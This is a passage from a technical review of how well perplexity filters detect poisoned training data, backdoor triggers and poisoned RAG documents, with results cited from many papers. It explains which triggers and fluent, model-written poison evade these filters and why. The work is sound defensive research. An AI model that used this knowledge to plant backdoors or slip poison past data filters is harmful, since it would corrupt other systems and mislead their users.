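Perplexity was good at detecting changes of style or domain, with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.989 across 12 such pairs of datasets. It was much worse at detecting changes of meaning. It did barely better than chance on film reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse the opinion, which are probably the closest of these tests to a fluent falsehood. Repetition pushed the AUROC far below 0.5. The worst result, 0.045, came from pairs in which the second sentence largely repeats the first but replaces a word with one of opposite meaning.

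These texts often contained enough information to tell them apart, but perplexity discarded most of it. A simple classifier trained on word counts, using labelled examples of both kinds of text, scored 0.775 on the edited reviews, 0.984 on the misspellings and 1.0 on the added phrase. The classifier needs examples of the attack, so its scores are an upper limit for comparison rather than results from an alternative method.

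Even the good results are a problem for a poison filter, because perplexity flags Yelp reviews among film reviews for their change of style, and it would flag the first honest documents from a new supplier, department or region for the same reason. The test also favoured perplexity, because the team had fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar dataset. Without that training, GPT-2's perplexity scores would reflect less of what is normal for the collection.

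### Typicality

One response to the image results is to stop treating high probability as a sign of normality. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is 1,000 heads, with an NLL of 0.51 per flip, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick. Nearly all real sequences have about 600 heads and an NLL close to the coin's entropy, 0.67 per flip. Sequences with an NLL close to the entropy form what information theorists call the typical set.

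Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a two-sided test for batches of inputs. They estimate the entropy as the mean NLL of the training data and reject a batch if its mean NLL is too far from that value in either direction. They set the threshold by measuring how much the mean NLL varies across many random batches of held-out clean data.

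With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, while flagging about 1% of clean batches. Detection improves with batch size because averaging reduces random variation. In the invented example above, the formulaic poison has a mean NLL of 3.0, and about 14% of clean articles score lower than that, so a single poisoned document doesn't stand out. The mean of ten poisoned documents is 3.5 standard errors below the clean mean. By chance, about one in 4,000 batches of ten clean articles would have a mean that low.

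To benefit, a developer needs to group the suspect documents, for example by the account that uploaded them, because a few poisoned documents mixed into a large random batch would hardly change its mean. The calculation also assumes that a clean batch is a random sample of the clean collection. Ten press releases from one honest company could fail the test together because they share a style.

Typicality also can't help when clean and poisoned data have the same distribution of scores. A PixelCNN trained on pictures of clothing gave pictures of letters almost the same distribution of scores as the clothing. The typicality test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters, fewer than the 5% of clean batches it flagged by mistake. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem explain that this can happen because the test corrects for the entropy of the clean data but not for that of the incoming data. For example,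 poison with an entropy of 3.5 and a divergence of 0.6 has an average NLL of 4.1, the same as the clean articles, even though it is six times as far from the scoring model.

### Comparing two models

Another response is to score each document with a second, reference model r and subtract. The average difference in NLL for text from P is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log q(x)+\log r(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,q)-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,r)$$

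The entropy cancels. Because the difference of two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, this is called a likelihood-ratio test.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a likelihood-ratio method for DNA. They trained a model on sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tried to recognise sequences from classes discovered later. Plain likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which is a poor guide to whether its class is new. They then trained a reference model on copies of the data with some letters changed at random, which destroyed the patterns specific to each class but left the overall composition roughly unchanged. Subtracting this model's scores raised the AUROC to 0.755. On images of clothing and handwritten digits, the same method raised the AUROC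 from 0.089 to 0.994.

The paper did not test the method on text, although it suggests that common function words could serve as the background. The benefit would depend on the choice of reference model. Suppose the reference has a divergence of 0.6 from both the clean articles and the formulaic poison. The average difference is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 for the articles and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for the poison, so the poison now scores higher, as it should. But if the reference was trained on little text like the poison and its divergence from it is 1.2, the poison's difference falls to 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7, and the poison again scores lower than the articles.

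A developer must therefore make an assumption about how the reference treats text that nobody has seen yet. Ren and colleagues used bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 to set the share of altered letters, then tested on bacteria discovered later. They add that simulated outliers can be used when no real ones are available. But Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that methods trained on artificially perturbed images fail on certain datasets.

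Removing entropy would help most with legitimate tables and lists of numbers, which would no longer stand out because both models find them hard to predict. It would help much less with a false statement in the style of the clean collection, because both models would find it about as probable as a true one. The ideal reference would be a model of the attacker's writing, which would turn the difference into the ratio in Bayes' rule, but building one requires examples of the attack.

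### When high perplexity is good evidence

A flag is evidence of poisoning to the extent that poisoned documents cross the threshold more often than clean ones. The odds that a flagged document is poisoned equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of recall to false positive rate.

That factor is large when the attack leaves tokens that almost no honest writer would produce, as random strings and much token-optimised poison do, and when those tokens make up enough of the text being scored. The scoring model also has to predict the clean documents well, as it does edited English prose. The collection should not mix these documents with tables, code or languages that the model predicts poorly, unless the developer calibrates a separate threshold for each kind of document. The developer also needs to rule out innocent causes of gibberish, such as a faulty file converter.

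Suppose one document in 1,000 is gibberish poison, and a filter catches 90% of these documents. If the filter also flags 1% of clean documents, a flagged document has about an 8% chance of being poisoned. In a uniform collection where the same threshold flags only one clean document in 10,000, the chance would be 90%.

A perplexity filter can flag fluent poisoned text less often than clean text. If it flags 5% of clean documents but only 1% of poisoned ones, a flagged document is about one-fifth as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random.

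## Which poisoned fine-tuning examples does it find?

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of perplexity filtering. They added 50 poisoned examples to the training set of a classifier that labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The examples were meant to make it label any sentence containing a chosen phrase, such as a film title, as positive. They were token-optimised, so many were not fluent English, which should have made them easier for a perplexity filter to find. The poison lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews by at most 0.1 percentage points, so normal testing would not have revealed it.

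The team scored all 6,970 training sentences with the smallest GPT-2 and counted how many poisoned ones a person would find by reading down from the highest perplexity. In the first 622 sentences, or about 9% of the data, the person would find 18 of the 50 poisoned sentences, averaged over three trigger phrases. That is a recall of 36% and a precision of 2.9%, or about 34 clean sentences for every poisoned one. A random 622 sentences would include four or five poisoned ones, so ranking by perplexity found about four times as many as chance.

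Wallace and colleagues attribute the weak result partly to clean reviews with complex language, such as "appropriately cynical social commentary aside, #9 never quite ignites". This was probably made worse because the texts were short. One odd word raises the perplexity of a ten-word sentence a lot, but so does a rare name or an unusual phrase in a clean sentence of that length.

They also ranked the examples by embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text, and texts the model treats as similar have embeddings close together. They used the poisoned classifier's embeddings to measure how far each training example was from the nearest misclassified test sentence containing the trigger phrase. This ranking found 42 of the 50 poisoned examples after 1,555 inspections, or 22% of the data. Recall was much higher, at 84%, but precision was only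 2.7%. Unlike perplexity, this method also requires the developer to know that an attack has happened and what the trigger phrase is.

### Poisoned code

Training files for code models are much longer than sentences from reviews. In *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2024) poisoned Python files so that the code-completion model CodeGen would suggest insecure code to particular programmers. About one file in 40 was poisoned. Each poisoned file contained a fixed piece of text and a few random tokens among hundreds or thousands of tokens of ordinary code.

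They tested three scores with the 350-million-parameter CodeGen, each based on a different expectation about the poison:

- **Perplexity under a clean model.** The random tokens should make poisoned files less probable, so the filter removes high scores.
- **Perplexity under the poisoned model.** A model that has trained on the poison should have memorised the fixed text, so the filter removes low scores.
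- **The largest jump between neighbouring tokens, under the poisoned model.** A random token straight after memorised text should produce a sharp rise in perplexity, so the filter removes files with the largest rise.

The table shows how much data a developer would have to remove to catch 80% of the poisoned examples. It covers nine datasets, each built to plant one vulnerability. The ranges for the first and third scores are calculated from the precision that Rubel and colleagues report.

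| Method | Share of files removed |
|---|---|
| Random removal | 80% |
| High perplexity, clean model | 48% to 73% |
| Low perplexity, poisoned model | 3% to 6% |
| Largest jump, poisoned model | 74% to 88% |

The clean model's perplexity was only slightly better than chance at finding the poison. Removing the 2% of files with the highest scores caught at most 3.18% of the poison, while random removal would have caught 2%. Rubel and colleagues explain that a few changed tokens barely affect the average over such a long file. The jump score did worse than random removal on four of the nine datasets, presumably because ordinary code also has sharp jumps, such as when a name the programmer chose follows predictable syntax.

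The poisoned model's perplexity did well on the original datasets, but the team suspected that it was mostly finding near-copies. They had made the poison by copying each original file dozens of times with small changes. When they built a dataset for one vulnerability with almost no near-copies, the backdoor still worked, but using the score to remove 2% of the files caught only 1% of the poison. Catching 80% meant removing about 72% of the data. Ordinary deduplication software can find near-copies, so the good result on the original datasets is weak evidence that the score is useful.

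### What the attacker changes

The results also depend on which part of an example the attacker changes. A fine-tuning example usually has an instruction, often with some text to work on, and a response for the model to learn. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024) list three types of trigger: inserted words or phrases, a particular style, and a particular sentence structure. They call poison "dirty-label" if the attacker also changes the response, and "clean-label" if the response stays correct.

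Rare words are the easiest triggers for a scoring model to detect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, inserted strings such as "GF" and "Qt" into sentences for translation. A scoring model would give these strings a low probability in most places, but averaging over a long text hides them, so methods such as ONION score the effect of each word separately.

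A natural phrase is much harder to detect. Raghuram and colleagues added "tell me seriously" to 181 positive film reviews without changing their labels. After fine-tuning, the model labelled 99% of negative reviews as positive when they contained the phrase. The phrase uses only common words, and though it may be slightly out of place in a review, many unpoisoned reviews contain stranger sentences.

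Triggers based on sentence structure can be even harder to find. Chen and colleagues rewrote some sentences to follow a fixed pattern that starts with a subordinate clause. Such sentences are common in honest text, so there is little reason for any one of them to score high. The pattern appears unusually often with the same response, but a score for a single example can't measure that. Perplexity varies more for style triggers. A style that was rare in the scoring model's training data would raise perplexity, but it would do so in honest text as well. To detect poisoning, Chen and colleagues instead group similar responses, while *GradSentry* (2026) examines the gradient of each example, the change it would make to the model's weights.

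Two recent papers found that the inputs of poisoned examples had lower perplexity than those of clean examples. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) measured perplexity with Llama3-8B, Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B and found a lower average for poisoned inputs, which it attributes to the ordinary instruction text they also contained. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) studies poison hidden in benchmarks and in training data offered to improve benchmark scores. It used GPT-2 and found a lower median perplexity for poisoned inputs on all three of its tasks. In both cases, a filter for high perplexity would have removed mostly clean examples.

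Attackers generally need more clean-label poison than dirty-label poison. Raghuram and colleagues poisoned 5% of the positive reviews in their clean-label tests, but only 0.2% to 0.5% of the negative reviews in their dirty-label tests. They also note that a mismatched instruction and response may be easy for a person or a statistical test to flag. Whether perplexity reveals the mismatch depends on which tokens the developer scores.

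### Scoring the response given the instruction

Let x be the instruction, including any text to work on, and y the response, with lengths of n_x and n_y tokens. The mean NLL of the whole example is

$$\frac{n_x\,\text{NLL}(x)+n_y\,\text{NLL}(y\mid x)}{n_x+n_y}$$

where NLL(y | x) is the mean NLL of the response's tokens when the scoring model has the instruction in front of it. A short response has very little weight in this average. Suppose that x is a 60-token review with a mean NLL of 3.5, and that y is a one-token label. If the scoring model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.01, the perplexity of the whole example is 31.3 with the correct label and 33.7 with the wrong one. No practical threshold would separate the two. The perplexity of the label alone, given the review, is 1.1 if it is correct and 100 if it is wrong.

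Scoring only the response has the opposite weakness. The model takes the instruction as context, but the instruction's tokens don't count towards the score, so gibberish in the instruction can go unnoticed if an ordinary response follows.

| Poison | Whole-example perplexity | NLL of the response given the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or garbled words in the instruction, correct response | Higher, mainly in short texts | Little change |
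| Natural phrase or common sentence structure, correct response | Little change | Little change |
| Wrong label | Little change | Higher, unless the scoring model has learned the poison |
| Fluent, predictable response | Often lower | Often lower |

In instruction tuning, which trains a model on many tasks written as instructions, the loss is usually the NLL of the response given the instruction. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on ten classification datasets with about 500 examples each, including 100 poisoned examples with wrong labels. They calculated the loss of every training example and removed the ones with the highest loss. The number they had to remove to filter out the poisoned examples depended heavily on how long the model had trained.

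| Passes over the training data (epochs) | Data removed to catch half the poison | Gain over random removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 2.2 times |
| 2 | 6.3% | 7.9 times |
| 6 | 53.2% | none |

The model learned the ordinary task faster than the backdoor. Before fine-tuning, it also predicted many clean examples poorly. After two epochs, it predicted most correct labels well but had not yet learned the wrong ones, so the wrong labels stood out. After six epochs, it had learned both. About one in six of the examples removed at two epochs was poisoned, a much higher share than in the film-review test.

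Removing the top 6.3% left about 50 poisoned examples, which was enough for the trigger to make the retrained model label 35.2% of negative test examples positive. The figure was 92.8% for an unfiltered model trained for ten epochs. Filtering also lowered accuracy on ordinary validation data by 3.0%. A developer would also have trouble choosing the right number of epochs, because the team had to know which examples were poisoned to see that two epochs worked better than six.

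*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) repeated the method with Llama-7B on 10,000 examples, 1% of which were poisoned to make the model refuse certain requests. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poisoned examples, about the same as removing half at random. The model had trained for six epochs, the setting at which Wan and colleagues had also found no benefit, so this was not a fair test of the filter at its best. But according to the paper, models learn refusals more easily than other responses, so stopping training earlier might not have helped.

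*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* used a model fine-tuned for two epochs, and the filter failed completely. The AUROC was 0.029 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 0.000 on both a tweet-sentiment task and FalseReject, a set of safe requests that models tend to refuse. The model had already learned the poisoned examples better than the clean ones, so nearly every poisoned example had a lower loss than nearly every clean one.

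An AUROC of zero is as informative as an AUROC of one if the developer knows to reverse the ranking. In this test, a filter for low loss would have separated the poison almost perfectly. Even a two-sided filter that removed 2.5% of clean examples from each end of the loss range would have caught nearly all of it on two of the three tasks. The same low-loss filter would have missed most of the wrong labels in Wan and colleagues' two-epoch test. Setting the threshold for low loss would also require trusted clean examples from the same training run, because training lowers the loss of clean training examples too.

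Poisoned text can score low even when the scoring model has not trained on it. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) considers vendors who supply subtly biased responses for instruction tuning. Gemma2-27B, an off-the-shelf Google model, gave the biased responses an average perplexity of 7.8 and the clean ones 14.1. These averages suggest that a filter for high perplexity would remove mainly clean responses, although they don't give a miss rate because they don't show how much the scores overlap. The biased responses were fluent and suited their instructions, so they lacked both features that make a poisoned response improbable.

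### Preference data

Developers also fine-tune models on preference data, in which each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as better. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on these comparisons. They poisoned examples by swapping the labels, so the model learned to prefer the response people had rejected. To create a backdoor, they also added a trigger to the prompt.

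Perplexity is almost no help in detecting swapped preference labels. Swapping the labels doesn't change the prompt or either response, so all three texts have the same perplexity as before. If an attacker picks pairs at random and adds no trigger, any score that treats the two responses alike has an AUROC of 0.5, however good the scoring model is.

The DPO loss does change, because it depends on which response is marked as better:

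$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here y_w is the response marked as better, y_l is the other response, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The score r̂ measures how much more probable a response is under the fine-tuned model than under the original model π_ref, and β is a constant. If r̂ is 2 higher for the better response, the loss is 0.13, and swapping the labels raises it to 2.13. A model trained only on clean comparisons would therefore tend to give swapped pairs a high loss.

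In practice, the developer has only a model trained on the poisoned data. Pathmanathan and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a dataset with 5% poison and removed the 10% of examples with the highest loss. This missed most of the poison, whether they had chosen which preference pairs to poison at random or by either of two measures of influence on training. This was probably because the model had already learned the swapped preferences, just as Wan and colleagues' model had learned its poisoned examples by the sixth epoch.

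Removing low-loss examples instead caught about 60% of one kind of poison, made from pairs on which a cleanly trained model had the strongest preference. That is six times better than chance, and about 30% of the removed examples would have been poisoned. The filter did not work well on the other two kinds, but the kind it caught is the most efficient for an attacker. About 212 such pairs, or 0.5% of the dataset, were enough to plant a backdoor, whereas randomly chosen pairs needed to make up roughly 4%. A low-loss filter might therefore force an attacker to use more poison. However, the test used ten times the 0.5% minimum, and the filter could do worse when the model has less poison to learn from.

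### A few hundred examples in a large dataset

The film-review and instruction-tuning datasets above contained only a few thousand examples, but real fine-tuning sets can be far larger. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters far more than their share of the dataset. This held for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples, and for GPT-3.5-turbo fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

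A filter therefore has the same number of poisoned examples to find but a growing number of clean examples it might wrongly flag. Suppose a dataset contains 250 poisoned examples, and a filter catches 80% of them and flags 1% of the clean ones.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 67% |
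| 100,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 2% |

The filter misses 50 poisoned examples in every row, and the extra clean data in the lower rows would do little to weaken their effect. To stop an attack that needs more than 100 poisoned examples to work, a filter must catch at least 60% of them if there are 250 and 90% if there are 1,000.

The film-review filter would work poorly for this problem. With the same error rates, it would miss 160 of 250 poisoned examples and flag about 8,700 of 100,000 clean ones. In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant a backdoor and 250 succeeded, so those results don't show whether 160 would be enough. The minimum for a fine-tuning attack may well be different.

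The fine-tuning poison used by Souly and colleagues might be easier to catch than a biased opinion or a refusal. Each example was a harmful request with a trigger, followed by a harmful answer. A scoring model trained to refuse such requests would probably give the answer a high NLL given the request, while a model without safety training might give it a fairly low one. Souly and colleagues did not test this, but they call for defences that still work when the number of poisoned examples stays constant as datasets grow.

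To keep false positives at 10 as the clean data grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, a developer has to lower the FPR from 1% to 0.01%. Only one in 10,000 clean examples then scores beyond the threshold, so the calibration sample needs at least 10,000 examples, and preferably several times more.

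## Which poisoned documents in a knowledge base does it find?

A perplexity filter is good at finding token-optimised documents in a knowledge base but poor at finding fluent ones. The retriever compares embeddings, not writing quality, so an attacker can get a document selected with either a string of tokens that nobody would write or ordinary sentences about the right subject. Only the unnatural string reliably raises perplexity.

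### Token-optimised documents

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B to measure the perplexity of documents built to reach the top of search results in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*. They sampled up to 100 queries from each of six test sets and compared four ways of making useless documents that the retriever might rank highly. The first was HotFlip, the token-by-token search described earlier, in a version based on an attack by Zhong and colleagues. The second replaced 30% of the tokens in genuine documents at random. The third added random noise to the numbers the retriever computes for a genuine document's tokens, then converted the result back into text. The fourth was the paper's own method. The table gives the mean perplexities for four of the test sets.

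| Collection | Average length of a genuine document | Random noise | 30% random tokens | HotFlip | The paper's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79 words | 3,002 | 2,889 | 8,022 | 231 |
| Quora (short user questions) | 11 words | 4,105 | 10,266 | 59,469 | 462 |
| FiQA (financial questions and answers) | 132 words | 2,533 | 1,664 | 6,072 | 159 |
| Touché-2020 | 292 words | 4,496 | 7,366 | 14,038 | 522 |

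The mean perplexity of HotFlip documents was above 6,000 on all six test sets. On Quora, Li and colleagues found that perplexity easily separates HotFlip documents from the genuine top results. They don't give a miss rate, and a few HotFlip documents could score low despite the high mean. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* cites a minimum of 1,000 under GPT-2, which is stronger evidence on this point because it concerns the lowest scores.

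The last column shows that the filter's success depends on how the documents were optimised. The documents from the newer method are also nonsense, but their mean perplexity is 27 to 129 times lower than HotFlip's. According to Li and colleagues, a perplexity filter does poorly at separating them from Quora's genuine top results. The method made little difference to human readers. Three experts in information retrieval read 30 documents from each method and judged that 90% of the newer ones and 87% of the HotFlip ones did not answer the query.

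Without the filter, HotFlip documents reached the top ten results for 45% to 77% of the sampled queries, so they can push useful documents out of the search results. They are less useful for planting a false answer. When Zou and colleagues tested the attack by Zhong and colleagues, its meaningless strings were retrieved but could not make a language model give the answer an attacker wanted. The filter therefore works best against an attack that mainly makes search results worse.

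These attacks also tend to require more access. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 earlier attacks on RAG systems, and seven of them need the retriever's parameters, which token searches commonly use to choose their substitutions. Attackers can sometimes get these easily, because many systems use a retriever that anyone can download. Zou and colleagues give the example of Nvidia's RAG program ChatRTX. But an attacker who writes fluent text may need only a way to add a document.

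### Five passages among millions

The best-known test of perplexity against fluent poisoned texts is in *PoisonedRAG*, where Zou and colleagues added five texts to a knowledge base for each question they wanted to control. They calculated the perplexity of all the poisoned and clean texts in three knowledge bases, which held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million clean texts. Any threshold that caught most of the poisoned texts also flagged a large share of the clean ones.

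The poisoned texts have normal perplexity because they are mostly ordinary language. GPT-4 wrote the part of each text that supports the false answer. In the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever, the rest is ordinary language too, so at most a wrong name or date is improbable.

A second version of the attack uses the retriever's parameters to optimise some of the tokens. Its AUROC was only slightly higher, and Zou and colleagues conclude that optimisation affected the quality of the text, but not substantially. Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a text, which probably helped to hide the effect. Suppose 20 optimised tokens have a mean NLL of 10, and the ordinary prose around them has a mean of 2.5. Alone, the 20 tokens would have a perplexity of about 22,000. In a 100-token passage, they would bring the perplexity to 55, and in a 1,000-token document to 14, compared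 with 12 without them. (This ignores any effect on the predictions that follow.) One response is to score parts of a document separately. *MIRAGE* argues that the usual test collections do not reflect the long, dense documents that working RAG systems often hold, so the problem may be worse in practice than in published tests.

Poisoned texts are also harder to pick out in a large knowledge base. An attacker who targets 100 questions would add 500 texts to the 2,681,468 clean ones in Natural Questions. At an FPR of 1%, a filter would flag about 26,800 clean texts, so even if it caught all 500 poisoned ones, fewer than 2% of the flagged texts would be poisoned. Zou and colleagues also tried their attack on a knowledge base of 21 million Wikipedia passages and, without access to the retriever, got the answer they wanted for 95% of the target questions from Natural Questions. A filter with a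 1% FPR would flag about 210,000 clean passages there.

A filter's flags are more likely to be correct at query time than at ingestion, because the retriever has already gathered the poisoned texts for the target question. For Natural Questions, 96% of the texts that the retriever selected for target questions were poisoned. Among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the retriever returned a poisoned text for at most 0.9%. If one query in 1,000 is a target and retrieves five poisoned texts, a filter that catches all five and has a 1% FPR would also flag about 50 clean texts. About 9% of its flags would be correct, roughly five times the share at ingestion.

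### Measured AUROC values

Two later papers compared fluent poisoned passages with clean passages that the retriever had selected, as a query-time filter must. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* studies documents that make a RAG system give vague answers instead of wrong ones. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies false evidence that makes an automated fact-checker reverse its verdict on a claim.

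| Source | Collection | Scoring model | Passages (poisoned / clean) | Mean perplexity (poisoned / clean) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | Natural Questions | Llama-2-7B | 275 / 495 | 12.2 / 29.0 | 0.548 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | HotpotQA | Llama-2-7B | 236 / 477 | 13.1 / 13.3 | 0.760 |
| *Beyond Explicit Refusals* | FiQA | Llama-2-7B | 275 / 488 | 11.4 / 20.1 | 0.197 |
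| Wu and colleagues | Fact-checking evidence | Unclear | 100 / 900 | Not given | 0.23 |

The scoring model in the last row is unclear because Wu and colleagues name only "cl100k_base", an OpenAI tokeniser, which cannot produce probabilities. Zou and colleagues name the same tokeniser for their test.

With samples of these sizes, chance could move an AUROC by about 0.04 in either direction. The result for Natural Questions is therefore close to chance, while the other three show real differences between poisoned and clean passages. In two of those three, the poisoned passages tend to have lower perplexity, so a filter that flags high perplexity would tend to pick out the clean ones.

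*Beyond Explicit Refusals* gives an example of a poisoned passage that contains little for a filter to detect. A user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. From clean documents, the system answers Bass Lake, California. The poisoned passage discusses the film's lakeside scenery and claims that archival records conflict about the setting. Given this passage, the system mentions Bass Lake and two other lakes and advises the user to consult several sources. The passage is somewhat pompous, and the organisation it cites appears to be invented, but its sentences are grammatical and stay on the subject. Attacks of this kind made Llama-2-7B give vague answers to 80–98% of test questions, depending on the collection.

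The mean perplexities in the table are a poor guide to how well the filter works. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the two means are almost equal, yet a poisoned passage has a higher perplexity than a clean one 76% of the time. On Natural Questions, the clean mean is more than twice the poisoned mean, yet the poisoned passage scores higher slightly more than half the time. A few clean passages with very high perplexities could explain both results. For example, five clean passages with perplexities of 7, 8, 9, 10 and 32 have a mean of 13.2. If every poisoned passage scored 13, the poisoned mean would be slightly lower than the clean mean, but each poisoned passage would score higher than four of the five clean ones, for an AUROC of 0.8.

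In this example, an AUROC of 0.8 isn't useful. A threshold of 12 would catch all the poison but also flag one clean passage in five. Raising the threshold to 32 would avoid flagging that clean passage, but the filter would then catch no poison. The poison's perplexity falls in the upper middle of the clean range, and a filter with a low FPR flags only the top. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* similarly concludes that on HotpotQA, a threshold low enough to catch the attack would also flag many legitimate documents.

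The mean perplexity of the poisoned documents varies little between collections, from 11.4 to 13.1, while that of the clean documents ranges from 13.3 to 29.0. For the same kind of attack scored by the same model, AUROC ranges from 0.197 to 0.760, and much of that variation seems to come from the clean text. A result on one knowledge base is therefore weak evidence about another, even if the developer knows which attack to expect.

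### When poisoned text scores lower

An AUROC of 0.23 means that a random poisoned passage has a higher perplexity than a random clean one only 23% of the time. Wu and colleagues tested 100 claims per collection, each with one poisoned passage and the nine most relevant clean passages. They describe a filter that misclassifies over 60% of the clean passages and catches fewer than 20% of the poisoned ones, so it would flag more than 540 clean passages and fewer than 20 poisoned ones. Less than 4% of the flagged passages would be poisoned, compared with 10% of all passages in the test. Deleting the flagged passages would therefore increase the proportion of poison in what the fact-checker uses.

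Language models wrote the poisoned passages in both papers, which probably explains the low scores. Scores can be low even when the scoring model did not write the passages. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Llama-2-7B scored passages written with the help of GPT-4.1 mini. The perplexities of these poisoned passages also varied little, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on FiQA, compared with 13.9 for clean passages. This uniformity could reveal the poison if a developer could gather many poisoned passages into one batch, but the attack adds only one document per question.

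A filter that flagged low perplexity instead of high would separate poisoned from clean passages better, but it would also flag many clean passages that are easy to predict. The AUROC would rise from 0.23 to 0.77 on the fact-checking passages and from 0.197 to 0.803 on FiQA. To catch 90% of the poison in FiQA, however, the filter would have to flag every passage with a perplexity below about 14, including nearly 40% of the clean ones. This is a rough estimate based on the means and standard deviations for FiQA, and it assumes that poisoned scores follow a normal distribution and clean scores a log-normal one.

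A filter for low perplexity would remove carefully edited explanations and keep fragments, tables and badly converted files, because low perplexity goes with complete sentences, standard vocabulary and a clear order of ideas. Perplexity does not measure reliability, but a collection's best-edited documents may well be among its more reliable ones. If an organisation's staff draft help pages with a language model, the filter might remove those pages too, because their perplexity could be as low as the poison's.

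A developer also can't know in advance whether to flag high or low perplexity. On HotpotQA, flagging low perplexity would reduce the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.240. To find out which to flag, the developer needs labelled examples of the poison, which could instead be used to train a classifier on much more than a single score. The right choice may also stop working, because an attacker who knows how a filter scores text can write text that passes it.

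### What one missed passage can do

The answer depends on the mix of poisoned and clean passages retrieved, so catching some poisoned ones can help even if others get through. Zou and colleagues measured how often their attack succeeded as they varied the number of poisoned texts among the five retrieved. These are the results for the version that needs no access to the retriever.

| Poisoned texts among the five retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO (web search) |
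|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

We can use these figures to estimate how well a filter would work if clean texts replaced the ones it removed. On Natural Questions, a filter with an 80% chance of catching each poisoned text, independently of the others, would reduce the attack's success rate from 100% to about 40%. At 95% recall, the rate would fall to about 12%. At 20% recall, which is more than the filter described by Wu and colleagues achieved, the attack would still succeed about 91% of the time.

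Misses are unlikely to be independent, because texts about the same question tend to resemble one another. If a filter with 80% recall caught all five texts for 80% of questions and none for the other 20%, the attack would succeed about 20% of the time instead of 40%, but the attacker would keep complete control of the answers to the questions where the filter caught nothing.

Some attacks need only one document. When Wu and colleagues added a single false passage per claim and gave GPT-4o ten retrieved passages, the model reversed its verdict on 21% to 48% of claims, depending on the collection. A filter can stop an attack like this only if it catches that one passage.

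## Do scores for parts of a document work better than one score for the whole?

Scoring a document in parts works better when only a small piece of it is improbable, because a single score averages that piece with the rest of the text. It makes little difference when the poison is fluent throughout.

Suppose a document's ordinary tokens have an NLL of 3 (a perplexity of about 20), and an attacker adds 20 tokens with an NLL of 8. The table shows how these tokens affect the perplexity of the whole document, and how the result changes if software instead scores smaller parts and keeps the highest score. The 20 tokens are assumed to be adjacent and in the same half of the document.

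| Length of document | Whole document | Higher-scoring half | Highest-scoring 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 33 | 55 | 2,981 |
| 2,000 tokens | 21 | 22 | 2,981 |

Scoring each half separately helps with the short document but hardly at all with the long one. A part's score stays the same regardless of the document's length only if the part is about as short as the anomalous text.

### Sliding windows

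A windowed filter computes each token's NLL, then averages the NLLs over every run of, for example, 20 consecutive tokens. The document's score is the highest of these averages. This adds hardly any computing time, because the scoring model still processes the text only once.

Jain and colleagues introduced a simpler version that cuts the text into consecutive blocks. A block boundary can split an odd passage in two. If ten of the 20 odd tokens fell in one 20-token block and ten in the next, each block would have a perplexity of 245, compared with 2,981 for a single block containing all 20.

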